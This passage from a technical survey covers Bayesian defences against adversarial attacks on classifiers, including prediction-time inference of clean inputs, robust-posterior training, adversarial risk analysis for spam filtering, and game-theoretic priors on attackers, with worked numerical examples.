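In a learned channel, a second neural network generates the attack distribution from an image and its label, much like the generator in amortised ADT. The two networks train against each other, as in a GAN. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) had already used a learned generator that took random noise as input and produced perturbations. As Arce and colleagues describe their version, the generator's objective doesn't reward variety, so nothing in it opposes the collapse that ADT's entropy term prevents.

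### Inferring the clean input at prediction time

The prediction-time defence assumes that the label depends on the clean input and that the attack changes only what the defender sees. For example, an altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. The model trains on clean data in the usual way, and deriving its prediction for an altered input takes three steps.

1. For fixed $\theta$ and $\phi$, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the hidden clean input:

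$$p(x\mid x',\theta,\phi)=\frac{p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,p(x\mid\phi)}{m_{\theta,\phi}(x')},\qquad m_{\theta,\phi}(x')=\int p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,p(x\mid\phi)\,dx.$$

2. Averaging $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ over this distribution gives a prediction for those parameter values. A clean input counts for more if it is plausible in its own right and if the attack would often turn it into $x'$.
3. The last average runs over the parameters. The observed input is itself data, so it changes their posterior from $p(\theta,\phi\mid D)$ to a distribution proportional to $m_{\theta,\phi}(x')\,p(\theta,\phi\mid D)$.

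Putting the steps together gives

$$p(y\mid x',D)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi\mid D}\Big[\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,p(x\mid\phi)\,dx\Big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi\mid D}\big[m_{\theta,\phi}(x')\big]}.$$

The formula applies to numerical predictions as well as classes, whereas the earlier Bayesian defence in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) covered only classification. The formula requires a model of clean inputs and the density of the channel. If the defender can run an attack but cannot calculate its density, as with many black-box attacks, they need likelihood-free inference, which works from simulations alone.

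Arce and colleagues avoid modelling clean images by using the training images themselves as the possible clean inputs. With $S$ parameter samples $\theta_s$ and $N$ training inputs $x_i$, the prediction from one sample is

$$p(y\mid x',\theta_s)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s)\,p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(x'\mid x_k,\theta_s)}.$$

Here the classifier processes only the training images, and the altered image only determines how much each of them counts.

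This approximation is crude for images, because the clean version of a new image is not in the training set. Suppose the channel is Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$, and the two closest training images are at distances of 8 and 8.5 from $x'$. The closer one gets about 15 million times as much weight as the other, so a single image determines the prediction. With $\sigma=2$ the ratio is only 2.8, but then many other images also affect the prediction, including those of other classes. Arce and colleagues attribute the method's reduced accuracy on unaltered images to this kind of oversmoothing.

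A generative model of images would be a better source of candidates. Purification methods already use one to remove the attacker's changes, but they usually restore a single image instead of averaging over the possible originals. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and reports 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

### Offline and online versions

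The offline version of the prediction-time defence skips the parameter update in step 3 and gives each parameter sample a weight of $1/S$. The online version keeps the update and weights each sample in proportion to

$$L_s(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s),$$

which measures how well that sample explains the observed input.

Suppose the clean image was either A or B, with equal prior probability, and both parameter samples give "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The samples differ in how an attacker targeting each one would alter the images.

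| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density of $x'$ if the clean image was A | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Density of $x'$ if the clean image was B | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Posterior probability of A | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Predicted probability of "stop sign" | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Offline weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Online weight | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The offline version gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.52. The online version gives it 0.39, because the observed image is four times as likely under $\theta_2$ as under $\theta_1$.

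The online version approximates the model's exact prediction better, but its reweighting helps only if the attacker's choice depended on an individual $\theta$. A real attacker cannot see a true $\theta$ behind the data. An attacker with full access to the defence can see the whole set of samples and will probably attack the averaged prediction. Their channel then depends on the set, not on which sample is correct, so every $\theta_s$ has the same $L_s$ and the online version reduces to the offline one.

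Both versions are slow. On one A100 graphics processor, with five parameter samples and 100 training images, Arce and colleagues measured 2,470 ms per MNIST image for the online version, compared with 1.60 ms for ordinary Bayesian prediction. Classifying the 10,000 MNIST test images would take nearly seven hours instead of 16 seconds. On a wine-quality data set, which has far fewer inputs per example, the times were 3.39 ms and 0.63 ms.

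Some of the computation for images may be avoidable. With the randomised gradient channel, each density is centred on an attacked training image, which does not depend on the new input. A defender could therefore compute these images once and store them. For all 60,000 MNIST training images and five parameter samples, they would take up about a gigabyte. New images would still match the training set poorly, though a larger sample would reduce the mismatch.

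The training defence moves the extra work to training. With MIX on MNIST, training took 4.69 ms per batch, compared with 2.48 ms for standard training, and prediction took no longer than usual.

### Building the channel into training

The training defence assumes that the label depends on a hidden altered version of the input. For each training example, the channel turns $x_i$ into an unobserved $x'$, and the label then comes from $p(y\mid x',\theta)$. Averaging over the unobserved version gives the likelihood

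$$p_{\mathrm{rob}}(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big],$$

and multiplying over the examples gives the robust posterior

$$p_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_{\mathrm{rob}}(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

Training labels don't usually arise this way, because people label pictures before anyone attacks them. The assumption is still useful because it raises the posterior probability of parameters that predict the right label after an alteration. To classify a new input, the defender averages $p(y\mid x',\theta)$ over the robust posterior, without trying to recover a clean version of the input.

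For a neural network the robust posterior has no usable formula, so Arce and colleagues use variational inference. Let $q_\psi(\theta)$ be an approximating distribution with adjustable settings $\psi$. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\bigg[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big]\bigg]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

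The difficulty is the logarithm outside the inner average. Its gradient is a ratio of two averages, and estimating each from a few samples gives a biased result. Jensen's inequality offers a way round this. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Exchanging them gives a lower bound:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\bigg[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big]\bigg]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

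A training step on this bound is straightforward:

1. Draw $\theta$ from $q_\psi$, written as a function of $\psi$ and random noise so that gradients can pass through the draw.
2. For each image in the batch, draw an altered version from the channel under that $\theta$.
3. Compute the log-probability of the correct label and adjust $\psi$ to raise it, minus the Kullback–Leibler penalty for straying from the prior.

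With $L=-\log p$, the bound contains the expected loss under an attack distribution, which also appears in the simplest averaged training objective. The Bayesian version adds a distribution over $\theta$. If $q$ could take any shape, the best choice would be proportional to $p(\theta)\exp\{-\sum_i\mathbb{E}[L_i(x')]\}$, by the same argument that identified $p^*$ for ADT. This is generally not the robust posterior, so a more flexible $q$ would not remove the error from Jensen's inequality.

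### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing as limits

Adversarial training is the special case of the training defence with no uncertainty about the attack or the parameters. To derive it, Arce and colleagues put all the channel's probability on the worst input $x_i^*$ within the budget, which turns the likelihood into $p(y_i\mid x_i^*,\theta)$. They then replace the posterior over $\theta$ with its most probable value and make the prior flat. Maximising the posterior is then equivalent to minimising the sum of the worst-case losses, which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues apart from a factor of $1/n$.

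A different prior gives adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images. That prior depends on the training images and the attack, so it is not a belief held before seeing the data. Arce and colleagues classify such methods as generalised Bayesian inference, which relaxes the usual rules for priors and likelihoods.

The derivation of adversarial training has a weakness, because the worst input depends on the correct label but the channel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ doesn't include the label. If the attack uses the label, the probabilities of the possible labels need not add up to one. Suppose the only classes are "stop sign" and "yield sign". If the attack on "stop sign" leaves that label with probability 0.3, and the attack on "yield sign" leaves that label with probability 0.2, the probabilities add up to 0.5. An attack on the model's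 predicted label avoids this problem because it is the same whichever label is being considered. Arce and colleagues use the prediction only when the true label is unavailable, so their label-based training channels are not strictly part of the model they define.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer cannot change under any perturbation below a certain $\ell_2$ length, which depends on the noise level and how decisive the vote is. It corresponds to a limit of the prediction-time defence with single values for $\theta$ and $\phi$, a Gaussian noise channel, and a flat prior over clean inputs. The noise density depends only on the distance between $x$ and $x'$. With a flat prior, the clean input given $x'$ therefore has the same Gaussian distribution,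 now centred on $x'$:

$$p(y\mid x')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(x',\sigma^2I)}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

This formula averages probabilities, which *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls "soft" smoothing, rather than counting votes, which it calls "hard" smoothing. Suppose there are two classes, and one gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on three noisy copies. That class wins the vote, but its average probability is only 0.43, so averaging picks the other class. The guarantee can be extended to soft smoothing.

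The flat prior makes every array of pixel values equally plausible, including random static. It therefore doesn't pull the inferred input towards a realistic picture, so this limit blurs the model's predictions without purifying the image.

### Why the two defences disagree

Arce and colleagues use a small regression problem to prove that the two defences generally give different predictions. Only the prediction-time defence includes uncertainty about the clean input. Whenever the channel leaves any such uncertainty, the variances of the two predictions cannot be equal for every observed input.

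A numerical version of the paper's example shows the size of the difference. Let $x$ have a standard normal distribution, let the attack add standard normal noise, and let $y$ have mean $\theta x$ and variance 1. Suppose the true slope $\theta$ is 2 and there are unlimited clean training data. The prediction-time defence learns the slope correctly. Given an observed input $x'=3$, its posterior for the clean input has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5, so its prediction for $y$ has mean 3 and variance 3.

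The training defence fits the same clean data with a likelihood of mean $\theta x$ and variance $1+\theta^2$, where the $\theta^2$ term is the extra spread in the labels that noise in the hidden input would cause. The data have no such extra spread, so a smaller slope fits them better under this likelihood. The posterior concentrates at a slope of about 1.34, so the prediction for $x'=3$ has mean 4.03 and variance 1.

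If the channel describes the attack correctly, the prediction-time defence is exactly right in this example, and the training defence's prediction is biased and overconfident. If the input of 3 was never altered, $y$ has mean 6 and both defences predict too low, with the prediction-time defence making the larger error. A channel that leaves some inputs unaltered would reduce that error.

### Which average to train on

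Under the training likelihood, a model that resists one attack can have a low loss even if another attack succeeds. This analysis is separate from Arce and colleagues' argument. Suppose two attacks on an image are equally likely, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.01 under the other. The exact loss is $-\log\big((0.9+0.01)/2\big)=0.79$. The Jensen bound averages the two losses, 0.11 and 4.61, to give 2.36. Worst-case training uses the larger loss, 4.61.

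The gradients differ even more. Holding the attacks fixed and writing $p_k$ for the probability of the correct label under attack $k$, the gradient of the exact log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_k.$$

An attack therefore gets weight in proportion to how well the model already resists it. In the example, the resisted attack gets 98.9% of the weight and the successful one 1.1%.

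These weights could be misleading, because $\log p$ also changes more slowly when $p$ is high. With two classes, its derivative with respect to the model's score for the correct label is $1-p$. Even with this factor, the resisted attack still contributes about nine times as much as the successful one to the gradient of the exact likelihood, whereas the successful attack contributes about ten times as much as the resisted one to the gradient of the Jensen bound.

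All these losses belong to one family. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the $t$-tilted loss as

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{tL_k}\Big),$$

which runs from the smallest loss, as $t\to-\infty$, to the largest, as $t\to\infty$. Substituting $L_k=-\log p_k$ shows that the exact likelihood has $t=-1$. The Jensen bound is the ordinary average at $t=0$.

| Objective | Tilt $t$ | Loss | Weight on resisted attack | Weight on successful attack |
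|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | −1 | 0.79 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Jensen bound | 0 | 2.36 | 50% | 50% |
| Positive tilt | 1 | 3.92 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Worst case | ∞ | 4.61 | 0% | 100% |

The same order holds in general because the tilted loss increases with $t$, a result that *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) also uses. ADT and the exact likelihood are on opposite sides of the average. With unrestricted attack distributions, ADT's objective $\lambda\log Z$ is, up to a constant, the tilted loss with $t=1/\lambda$ for perturbations drawn uniformly from the budget.

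The problem is worse for a channel that often leaves images clean, as MIX does 40% of the time. Suppose a model is certain of the correct label on clean images but gives it a probability of only 0.01 under each of MIX's three attacks. The exact loss is 0.90, and it could not exceed 0.92 however badly the model did under attack, because the clean case alone contributes 0.4 to the label's probability. The attacks together get 1.5% of the gradient weight. With the Jensen bound, the loss is 2.76 and the attacks get 60% of the weight.

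Although the Jensen bound only approximates the exact likelihood, it is a better training objective for a defender who predicts after seeing the altered input. This defender sees one $x'$ and answers with $p(y\mid x',\theta)$. The expected log loss of that answer is the average of the separate losses across possible attacks, which is the quantity in the bound. The exact likelihood scores a forecast made before the altered input arrives, when the forecaster can average the model's answers over every possible attack.

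However, averaging log-probabilities does not give a proper likelihood, because the exponentiated averages need not sum to one over the labels. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, where they studied the same choice for harmless changes such as crops and flips. In the two-attack example with two classes, the exponentiated averages are 0.095 for the correct label and 0.315 for the wrong one, a total of 0.41.

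Dividing 0.095 by the total gives 0.23, the probability obtained by averaging the model's scores, or logits, over the two attacks. The Jensen loss of 2.36 is the log loss of that averaged prediction, 1.46, plus 0.89 for the shortfall. This extra term is zero only when the model gives the same prediction under both attacks. The bound therefore rewards consistency as well as accuracy, much as adversarial logit pairing does through an explicit penalty.

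Nabarro and colleagues also described bounds closer to the exact likelihood. These take the log of an average over $K$ samples and become tighter as $K$ grows. In the two-attack example, the loss falls from 2.36 with one sample to 1.57 with two and 0.96 with five, and approaches 0.79 as $K$ grows further. A tighter bound therefore gives less protection against the successful attack.

Arce and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on MNIST using the MIX channel. For the Jensen bound, using more samples makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't change the objective. The table gives mean accuracy under a PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, with standard deviations in brackets.

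| Samples $K$ | Jensen bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% (27) | 71% (24) |
| 5 | 77% (15) | 63% (14) |
| 10 | 76% (19) | 71% (2) |
| 50 | 83% (14) | 74% (9) |

They concluded that noisy gradients limit training more than the looseness of the Jensen bound does. The rise from 67% to 83% supports the claim about noise. But the tighter bound's gradient gives less weight to attacks that succeed, which could also explain its lower accuracy for every $K$ above 1. The evidence for either explanation is weak. The two objectives are identical when $K=1$, so the four-point gap in that row is due to chance, and the gaps in the other rows are no larger than the biggest standard deviations.

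## Beliefs about the attacker's aims and knowledge

The attack distributions described so far start from an attack algorithm or from a formula that gives higher probability to attacks that cause higher loss. A defender who knows something about the attacker can start from that knowledge instead. For example, a spammer profits when a message gets through, but disguising the message takes effort or makes it less clear. The spammer also has some idea of what the filter blocks. These factors determine which disguise the spammer would choose, so the defender's uncertainty about them leads to uncertainty about the attack.

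### Games with known costs

Dalvi and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to machine learning in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which treats tasks such as spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The natural solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own, but finding one is too complex in such a general game. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, describe the simpler procedure that Dalvi and colleagues used:

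1. The defender computes the best classifier for unaltered data.
2. The adversary works out the best attack on that classifier.
3. The defender computes the best classifier against that attack, and the two sides continue in turn.

Each side has to solve the other's problem, so Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both know all the parameters, including each other's costs, that each knows the other knows them, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption was very strong, but most later work kept it.

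*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial training as a game in which the attacker sees the model before acting and gains exactly what the defender loses. This assumes that the defender knows the attacker's aim.

When the defender knows the costs exactly, a single alteration of each item has probability 1. This is a point estimate of the attack, and it gives no guarantee if the attacker does something else.

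### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, replaces the known costs with probability distributions. It advises only the defender and treats the attacker's decision as a random quantity. Let $\psi_D(d,a)$ be the defender's expected utility from defence $d$ against attack $a$. The defender chooses

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a \psi_D(d,a)\,p_D(a\mid d),$$

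where $p_D(a\mid d)$ is the defender's probability that the attacker will respond to $d$ with $a$. The defender estimates it by simulation:

1. Draw a possible utility function and a possible set of beliefs for the attacker.
2. Compute the attack that would maximise that attacker's expected utility.
3. Repeat many times, and use the share of draws in which $a$ comes out best as the estimate of $p_D(a\mid d)$.

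Each simulated attacker uses its single best attack, unless several tie. The resulting distribution over attacks is spread out because the defender is uncertain about the attacker's aims and knowledge, whereas ADT uses an entropy term to spread the probability and keep the training attacks varied.

For classification, Naveiro and colleagues suggest gamma distributions for what the attacker gains or loses from each outcome, because the defender can set their mean and spread separately. They also suggest a beta distribution for the attacker's belief about the chance of detection, centred on $r$, the defender's own probability that the item is malicious. With $r = 0.7$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, its parameters are 14 and 6. Centring it on $r$ assumes that attackers are roughly right about the classifier on average, which may not hold for an outsider who has never tested it.

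The attacker's knowledge also affects how much the defender has to model. If attackers see the defence before they act, as in a white-box attack, the defender needs distributions only for their utilities and for how likely they think each outcome is. If they act without seeing it, the defender also needs to model their beliefs about which defence is in place. Those beliefs depend on what attackers think the defender expects of them, which adds another level of beliefs, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues propose adding levels until the defender has no more information, then using a non-informative distribution for the last one. This makes the calculation possible, but the choice of defence may still depend on that last distribution.

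### Two possible origins for one email

A small example shows how beliefs about a spammer change a filter's answer. Suppose that the filter looks for only two words, "prize" and "meeting", and that a spammer can add "meeting" to an email that contains only "prize". Spam makes up 40% of all email. Before any attack, the relevant emails have these frequencies:

| Words in the email | Share of spam | Share of legitimate email |
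|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 10% | 1% |
| "prize" and "meeting" | 1% | 3% |

A spammer gains from adding the word if they expect it to reduce the chance of detection by more than it costs, with the cost measured as a fraction of the value of getting an email through. The defender treats the expected reduction as uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 and the cost as uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.3, independently of each other. The defender therefore expects spammers to add the word 70% of the time.

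For an observed email $x'$, the filter adds up all the originals $x$ that could have produced it:

$$p(\text{spam}\mid x')\;\propto\;p(\text{spam})\sum_x p(x'\mid x,\text{spam})\,p(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

Here $p(x'\mid x,\text{spam})$ is an adversarial channel based on beliefs about the spammer. Nobody disguises legitimate email, so its score is $p(\text{legitimate})\,p(x'\mid\text{legitimate})$. For an email with both words, the spam score is $0.4\times(0.01+0.7\times0.10)=0.032$ and the legitimate score is $0.6\times0.03=0.018$, so the probability of spam is 0.64. The table compares this result with two other assumptions about the spammer.

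| Assumed chance that the spammer adds "meeting" | Probability of spam, "prize" only | Probability of spam, both words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

The last row shows what a defender would get by treating the average drop (0.25) and the average cost (0.15) as known. This defender would expect every spammer to add the word, and so would conclude that an email with only "prize" could not be spam. A spammer who did not add the word would get every such message through. The defender who allows for both kinds of spammer catches both emails at a threshold of 0.5, but also blocks the 3% of legitimate email that contains both words. If blocking a legitimate email were three times as bad as missing spam, the threshold would be 0.75 and the filter would let both emails through.

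### The spam-filter experiment

Rios Insua and colleagues tested the approach on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with data on 54 words and symbols. Their baseline was naive Bayes, a classifier that treats words as independent within each class, adjusted to treat one kind of error as worse than the other. The attacker could add one "good word" to each spam message, meaning a word common in legitimate email but not in spam. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data.

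Their defence, ACRA, sums over the possible original emails, as in the two-word example, and simulates the attacker to get the probabilities. If a filter records only whether each word is present, an email with 20 of the words has at most 21 possible originals: the email itself and the 20 versions with one word removed.

| Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate email blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
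| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, under attack | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| ACRA, under attack | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

The published false-positive rate for naive Bayes is 0.680, which must be a misprint for 0.068. A filter that blocked 68% of legitimate email would be about 51% accurate without an attack, whereas a rate of 6.8% fits the accuracy in both rows.

In a batch of 1,000 emails with the same share of spam, adding one word would raise the number of spam messages that naive Bayes misses from about 75 to 197. ACRA would miss about 70. It would also block about 12 legitimate emails, compared with 41 for naive Bayes. The share of spam that naive Bayes missed under attack varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for ACRA.

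ACRA did better under attack than naive Bayes did without an attack. Rios Insua and colleagues mention Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that allowing for an adversary regularises the model and so improves it in general. The two-word example suggests another possible reason. If most spammers disguise their emails, an undisguised email is more likely to be legitimate than it looks, so the filter raises fewer false alarms. This benefit would shrink, or become a disadvantage, if many spammers left their emails undisguised.

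The experiment covers only one kind of disguise, but spammers also misspell words or replace them with synonyms, as *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* describes. Simulating the attacker's choices assigns probabilities only to attacks the defender has listed, so a missing type of attack gets probability zero, much like a perturbation outside a fixed budget.

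### Sampling the originals

ACRA needs a model of how often each possible email occurs in each class. Naive Bayes provides one, but most modern classifiers only predict a label for a given input. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues avoided this requirement in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* by sampling possible originals with approximate Bayesian computation, a form of likelihood-free inference. In outline, it works as follows:

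1. Draw a clean item as a candidate original.
2. Draw the attacker's utilities and beliefs, compute the best attack on the candidate and apply it.
3. Keep the candidate if the result is close enough to the observed item.
4. Repeat, then average the classifier's predictions for the candidates kept.

Arce and colleagues point out that this approach works less well as the number of input values grows, because close matches become rare. Suppose that each value of a simulated item matches the observed one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All 54 values would match in about one draw in 300, and all 784 values in about one draw in $10^{36}$. A looser definition of "close enough" produces more matches but also admits originals that could not have led to the observed item. For large problems, Gallego and colleagues propose moving the defence to the training stage.

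Simulating the attacker also requires a realistic idea of the attacker's goal, which may be something other than a wrong label. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, also consider attackers who want to change the model's whole predictive distribution, including its uncertainty. For example, an attacker who wants a fraud detector to send thousands of harmless payments to human reviewers would choose different alterations from one who wants a single payment to pass.

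### Whether an opponent should have a prior

Adversarial risk analysis follows an approach to games that Kadane and Larkey defended in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). They argued that a player should treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain event, assigning probabilities to the possible moves and maximising expected utility, with no need for an equilibrium.

John Harsanyi, a game theorist known for his work on private information, replied that this approach discards useful information. If both players are rational and expect each other to be, game theory can identify which beliefs about the opponent make sense. Adversarial risk analysis partly answers this objection because the defender derives the probabilities from the attacker's decision problem.

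Harsanyi's method for games with unknown aims gives each player a private "type", which determines that player's utilities and beliefs. All types come from a prior that both players know. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this common prior unrealistic in security, where attackers try to conceal information. But it determines what each side believes about the other, what each believes the other believes, and so on. Without it, the defender has to stop at some level of this reasoning and make an assumption.

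Another objection to priors on opponents concerns attackers who find out what the defender has chosen. Suppose that the defender can choose between two defences with these losses:

| Defence | Loss to attack 1 | Loss to attack 2 | Expected loss if attack 1 has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.1 |

A defender who trusts the prior picks A. A defender using the minimax rule, which minimises the largest possible loss, picks B because its loss is never more than 5. An attacker who learns that the defender picked A can choose attack 2 and inflict a loss of 10.

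Attack 2 does more damage than attack 1 against both defences, so an attacker who cared only about damage would use it without learning anything about the defence. By giving attack 1 a probability of 0.9, the defender assumes that something makes attack 2 less attractive, such as its cost, a lack of skill or a different aim. The prior is a mistake if that reason no longer holds once the attacker sees how much there is to gain against defence A.

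### Beliefs that depend on the defence

Bayesians reply that the defender should use a separate probability for each defence. In adversarial risk analysis, the forecast $p_D(a\mid d)$ depends on the defence $d$, so the defender can account for the attacker's response before choosing.

Suppose that attackers see the defence and want to do damage, and that attack 2 has an extra cost $C$, measured in the same units as damage. Attack 2 does only 1 unit more damage than attack 1 against B, so it is worthwhile only if $C$ is below 1. It does 10 units more against A, so it is worthwhile there only if $C$ is below 10. If the defender thinks that $C$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, the probability of attack 2 is 0.5 against A and 0.05 against B. The expected losses are 5.0 for A and 4.05 for B, so the defender picks B.

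If $C$ could be anything up to 40, the probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.025. The expected loss would be 2.5 for A and about 4.03 for B, so A would be the better choice even though the attacker can see the defence. Taking the attacker's response into account therefore doesn't always lead to the minimax choice.

The attacker's knowledge can matter as much as the cost. Suppose instead that the attacker normally uses attack 1 with probability 0.9, but learns about the defence with probability $\ell$ and then does as much damage as possible. The expected losses are

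$$\text{A: } 1+9\ell,\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 4.1+0.9\ell.$$

A is better as long as $\ell$ is below about 0.38, so the choice depends partly on how likely the attacker is to discover the defence. For a model with published weights, $\ell$ is close to 1. For a spam filter, it may rise over time as spammers send test messages and see which ones get through.

### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian calculation can also reproduce the minimax choice. Let $q$ be the probability of attack 2, and suppose it is the same for both defences. The expected loss is $10q$ for A and $4+q$ for B, so A is better when $q$ is below $4/9$. The least favourable prior is the value of $q$ that maximises the defender's lowest achievable expected loss. That loss is $10q$ up to $q=4/9$ and $4+q$ above it, so it rises with $q$ and reaches its maximum of 5 at $q=1$. The best defence at $q=1$ is B, which is also the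 minimax choice, with a worst-case loss of 5.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two values agree in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided that the defender may choose at random. A defence that is best under the least favourable prior can still allow a larger loss than expected, as in the earlier game with alterations $u$ and $v$. There the prior gives $u$ a probability of $1/3$, and both settings have an expected loss of 0.67, so a Bayesian defender would have no reason to prefer either setting or any mixture of them. But always choosing setting A lets an attacker inflict a loss of 2, three times the expected loss under the best mixture.

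A least favourable prior also depends on the losses, not on evidence about the attacker. If defence B's loss under attack 1 in the table above were 9 instead of 4, the least favourable probability of attack 2 would fall from 1 to 0.64, although the defender would have learned nothing about the attacker. A defender who adopts such a prior does so as a precaution and shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

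Robust Bayesian methods, which Rios Insua and colleagues recommend for further research, offer a compromise. The defender specifies a range of plausible priors and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that range. If attack 2 has a probability of at most 0.3, the largest expected losses are 3.0 for A and 4.3 for B, so the defender picks A. If the probability could be as high as 0.6, the largest losses are 6.0 for A and 4.6 for B, so the defender picks B. The defender only has to judge whether the probability could exceed $4/9$.

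Repeated attacks let the defender correct a poor prior. Rios Insua and colleagues give an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. When both players learned only from their own rewards, play converged poorly. When one player also estimated the opponent's moves from the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, that player reached their preferred outcome.

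An attacker who understands this kind of learning may try to exploit it. Suppose the defender starts by counting one imaginary use of each attack, adds each observed attack to the count, and picks the defence with the lower expected loss. The attacker uses attack 1 ten times to make A look safe, then switches to attack 2. The defender then loses 10 in each of eight rounds before returning to B. The defender's total loss over the 18 rounds is 84, whereas a defender who always used B would lose 80. The deception gains the attacker little here because the defender loses almost nothing during the first ten rounds. It would be far more effective if the later targets were more valuable than the earlier ones.

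## Uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about attacks

A posterior over a network's weights represents the uncertainty left by limited data, since many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, while a distribution over attacks represents uncertainty about the attacker. With a hundred times as many clean training images, the standard deviation of a well-determined weight would fall to about a tenth of its value, but the probability that the attacker has a budget of 3 instead of 1 would stay the same. The defender may learn the attacker's budget from an intercepted attack, but would learn almost nothing new about clean images.

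A method can include either kind of uncertainty, both or neither. For example, *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) combined a distribution over weights with a single worst attack for each image.

| | One attack per image, or none | Distribution over attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One setting of the weights | Ordinary training, PGD training | ADT, ATENT, Abram |
| Distribution over weights | Ordinary Bayesian neural networks, Adv-BNN | BAL, the training defence of Arce and colleagues |

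Only the methods in the right-hand column model uncertainty about the attack. But some researchers have argued that modelling uncertainty about the weights protects a network by itself, even if the network is never trained on attacks.

### Why averaging over weights might help

The corners of MNIST images, which are black in every training image, illustrate the argument. In a fully connected network where black is input as 0, the weights attached to a corner pixel never affect the output during training. Without a penalty on large weights, ordinary training leaves these weights at their random starting values, and an attacker can exploit them by brightening the corners. In a Bayesian neural network, the posterior for these weights equals their prior, because the data carry no information about them. The prior is centred on zero, so the weights' effects tend to cancel when the network averages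 predictions over the posterior.

Suppose the correct class has a linear score that depends on 60 such pixels, their weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker can brighten each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who brightens only the pixels with negative weights lowers a single network's score by 3.6 on average. The best attack on the average score of 50 sampled networks lowers it by about 0.5, and with 5,000 networks the drop is about 0.05.

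Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended this idea to every direction in which the data do not vary. They assume that the images lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, known as the data manifold. Their theorem states that, in a certain limit, the average gradient of the loss is zero at almost every point $x$ on this surface:

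$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]=0.$$

The argument has four steps.

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so any remaining gradient points away from it.
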